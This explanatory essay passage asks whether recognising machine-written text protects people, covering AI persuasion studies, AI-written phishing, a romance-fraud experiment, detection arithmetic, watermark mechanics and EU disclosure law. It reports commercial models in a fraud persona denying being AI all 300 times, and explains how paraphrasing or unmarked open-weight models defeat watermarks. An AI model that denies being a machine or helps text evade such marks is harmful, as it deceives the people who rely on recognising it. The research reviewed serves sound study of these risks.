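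Labels probably matter more when a message's value depends on who sent it. An argument about drug imports can be just as good if a machine wrote it, but an apology usually can't. Zhu and Molnar found that people who knew AI had written a personal message thought the sender lazy and insincere. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a bigger penalty for messages that sound more personal than the ones they tested, which were factual and cited experts.

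A label might also make people leave the conversation. Everyone in the British experiment had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who gets an unwanted message from a campaign's chatbot can close the window. Recognising the chatbot as a machine could protect people who never start talking to it, and experiments that pay participants to talk would not detect this effect.

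### Persuaders that outperform experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most conversations, the partner tried to change the participant's opinion on a British policy issue. The models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The equivalent figure was 8.3 points for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 4.7 for ordinary online workers.

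The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

The experiments can't compare people who recognised the machine with people who didn't, because the researchers neither told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine nor asked them to guess. Most people took part more than once, and the question could have affected their later conversations. Participants did have clues, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

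In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. Participants then rated it 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but it became 4.2 points less persuasive, which brought it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. It probably became less persuasive because it could fit in only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Seeming more human may have helped a little, but evidently not enough to make up for the lost claims. A political campaign that cares only about changing minds might therefore do better with an AI that people can easily recognise as a machine.

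Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, even though noticing them could have offered protection. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Someone who recognises that they are talking to a chatbot still has to work out which of its claims are false.

### Phishing and romance fraud

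Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which researchers sent test emails and counted the people who clicked. The click rate was 12% for the control emails and 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that AI produced without human help. Since the human experts' emails got as many clicks as the AI's, being sure that a person wrote an email evidently does not protect the recipient.

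Recognising that a machine wrote an email is also weak evidence of fraud, because honest people use models to write emails too. Suppose that one email in 1,000 is a phishing attempt, and that machines write 90% of the phishing emails and 50% of the honest ones. If a recipient correctly recognises an email as machine-written, the chance that it is phishing rises only from one in 1,000 to about one in 556. Checking whether the sender's address is real would be more useful.

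A more recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), collected 1,436 ratings of AI-generated phishing messages. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. These survey answers may differ from what people do with their own email, and there is no comparable figure for human-written messages.

A victim of romance fraud has much more time to notice that they are talking to a machine. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 participants exchanged messages for a week with two partners whom they believed to be people. One was a person and the other was a language model with an invented life story. Both eventually asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the person persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the model more.

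Some participants became suspicious, usually because the model seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked whether her new friend was using AI and accepted the explanation that he was typing between work projects. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues directly asked three commercial models playing the same kind of character whether they were AI, and the models denied it all 300 times.

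When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret earlier oddities once they know the truth. That could explain why participants felt they had known all along, but it can't by itself explain why they chose the right partner. If all 22 had been guessing, 20 or more would have been right only about once in 16,500 attempts. The conversations must have contained usable clues, but participants had lacked a reason to act on them.

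This is the best evidence for the third claim, since a warning at the start of the week might have protected several people. But in real life, nobody can tell a lonely person that exactly one of two new friends is a machine. The experiment was also small, recruited mostly from a university population, and required participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is also a far smaller step than handing over savings.

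### What recognition has to achieve in time

When a harm depends on machine-generated text passing as human, it can be prevented if the right person recognises the machine early enough and acts. Who that person is, how early is enough and what they must do vary from one harm to the next.

| Harm | Who has to recognise the machine | How soon | What they then have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The recipient, or a filter that sees the message first | Before a click or reply, often within minutes | Contact the supposed sender by another route |
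| Romance fraud | The victim, or somebody the victim listens to | Before any money leaves, usually within weeks | End contact and refuse to pay |
| Fake grassroots support | The platform, or a reader who can prove it to others | Before the vote or decision that the posts target | Remove the accounts and tell people who saw the posts |

Of these, romance fraud suits the argument best, because the victim has plenty of text and time to judge it, and learning that a machine wrote it would matter a great deal to them. A 60-word email from someone's supposed boss gives the reader little text and almost no time.

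Every step has to succeed, so the share of harm that recognition prevents is a product:

share prevented = share questioned × recall × share caught in time × share acted on

Suppose that people question 20% of fraudulent messages, recognise 90% of those, do so in time in half of those cases, and then act on what they recognised 80% of the time. They would prevent about 7% of the harm. A perfect detector would raise this only to 8%, because people would still use it on just a fifth of the messages. If they questioned 60% of the messages, they would prevent about 22% of the harm, even if they still recognised only 90% of those they questioned. An automatic filter could therefore prevent more harm than a better tool that people have to remember to use.

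The formula describes protection of the message's recipient. A platform that detects a machine later protects other people. If a fraudulent account would contact 50 new people a day for 30 days, removing it after ten days spares 1,000 people. The other 500 have already received the messages, and some may have paid. They benefit only if the platform also warns them before they pay.

Platforms can't rely on ordinary content filters to find such accounts. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-fraud conversations, and no tool flagged more than 18.8% of them. The researchers inspected the flags and found that every one was a false alarm about an innocent remark. The tools mainly detect content such as abuse and threats, and these conversations were friendly. A detector of machine-written text might do better, but the platform would need to read the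 messages, which end-to-end encryption prevents.

Developers mostly uncover covert political campaigns through their customers' accounts. Late exposure is more useful against these campaigns than it is to someone who has already lost their savings, because it can at least discredit the appearance of popular support. The change in people's opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, an election could take place before the effect fades.

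### Marks built into the text

If no natural difference between human and machine text is dependable, developers could add a watermark by secretly favouring certain words, which a program later counts. In a common version, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to choose which half of the vocabulary to favour. The selection looks random and changes at every step, but a checker with the key can reconstruct it for every position in a text.

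If the software multiplies the probability of every listed token by b, and the listed tokens originally had a combined probability of g, the chance of picking one becomes

b × g / (b × g + 1 − g)

With b = 3 and g = 0.5, that is 75%, compared with about 50% in human text. Even in a text of only 64 tokens, having 48 on the lists is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance, a level that unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 times. The false-positive rate follows mostly from the arithmetic of the lists, so it should be about the same for a schoolchild, a language learner and a novelist. This is an advantage over other detectors, whose false-positive rates have to be measured on samples of each group's writing.

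The pattern works only where the model has some choice of words. If "jelly" has a 98% probability after "Peanut butter and" but isn't on the list, tripling the probability of the listed tokens raises their combined chance from at most 2% to about 6%, and the model still nearly always writes "jelly". Quotations, standard phrases and much computer code therefore carry only a weak mark.

Rewriting does more damage. Because each list depends on the previous token, a token still counts as evidence only if both it and the one before it survive. If a rewriter keeps 60% of the tokens at random, only 36% of neighbouring pairs survive. The share of tokens on their lists then falls from 75% to about 59%, and the checker needs about 490 tokens instead of 64 to reach the same level of evidence. Most emails are shorter than that. This fits Sadasivan and colleagues' finding that repeated paraphrasing makes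 the detector miss most watermarked passages.

A more basic weakness is that the software that runs the model adds this mark, and the developer doesn't always run that software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without the marking step. People who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to do this, so a missing mark is no evidence that a person wrote the text. When a mark is present, it protects the recipient of a message only if their email or messaging app checks for it and warns them before they respond.

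### Disclosure under European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required both disclosure and marking since 2 August 2026. A separate regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but didn't change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

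According to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry a machine-readable mark. Generative systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the advice site ComplianceHub, while newer ones must do so from the day they launch. In October 2026, customer-service chatbots must already be identified as AI, but many established models can still lawfully produce unmarked text.

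Publishers also have to disclose machine-generated text on matters of public interest. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, notes that text is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. A newspaper therefore might not have to label machine-written articles that its editors have checked.

These rules could make unmarked text from mainstream assistants much rarer, which would give platforms something to check for, but romance fraudsters already break more serious laws and are unlikely to comply. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves should help most when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human, and it adds almost nothing when they already know they aren't, as in the British experiment.

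Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would therefore add a duty to disclose what a persuasive chatbot is meant to achieve. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisements to name their sponsors. They argue that the disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit, because campaigns would have to report their own aims and could misreport them.
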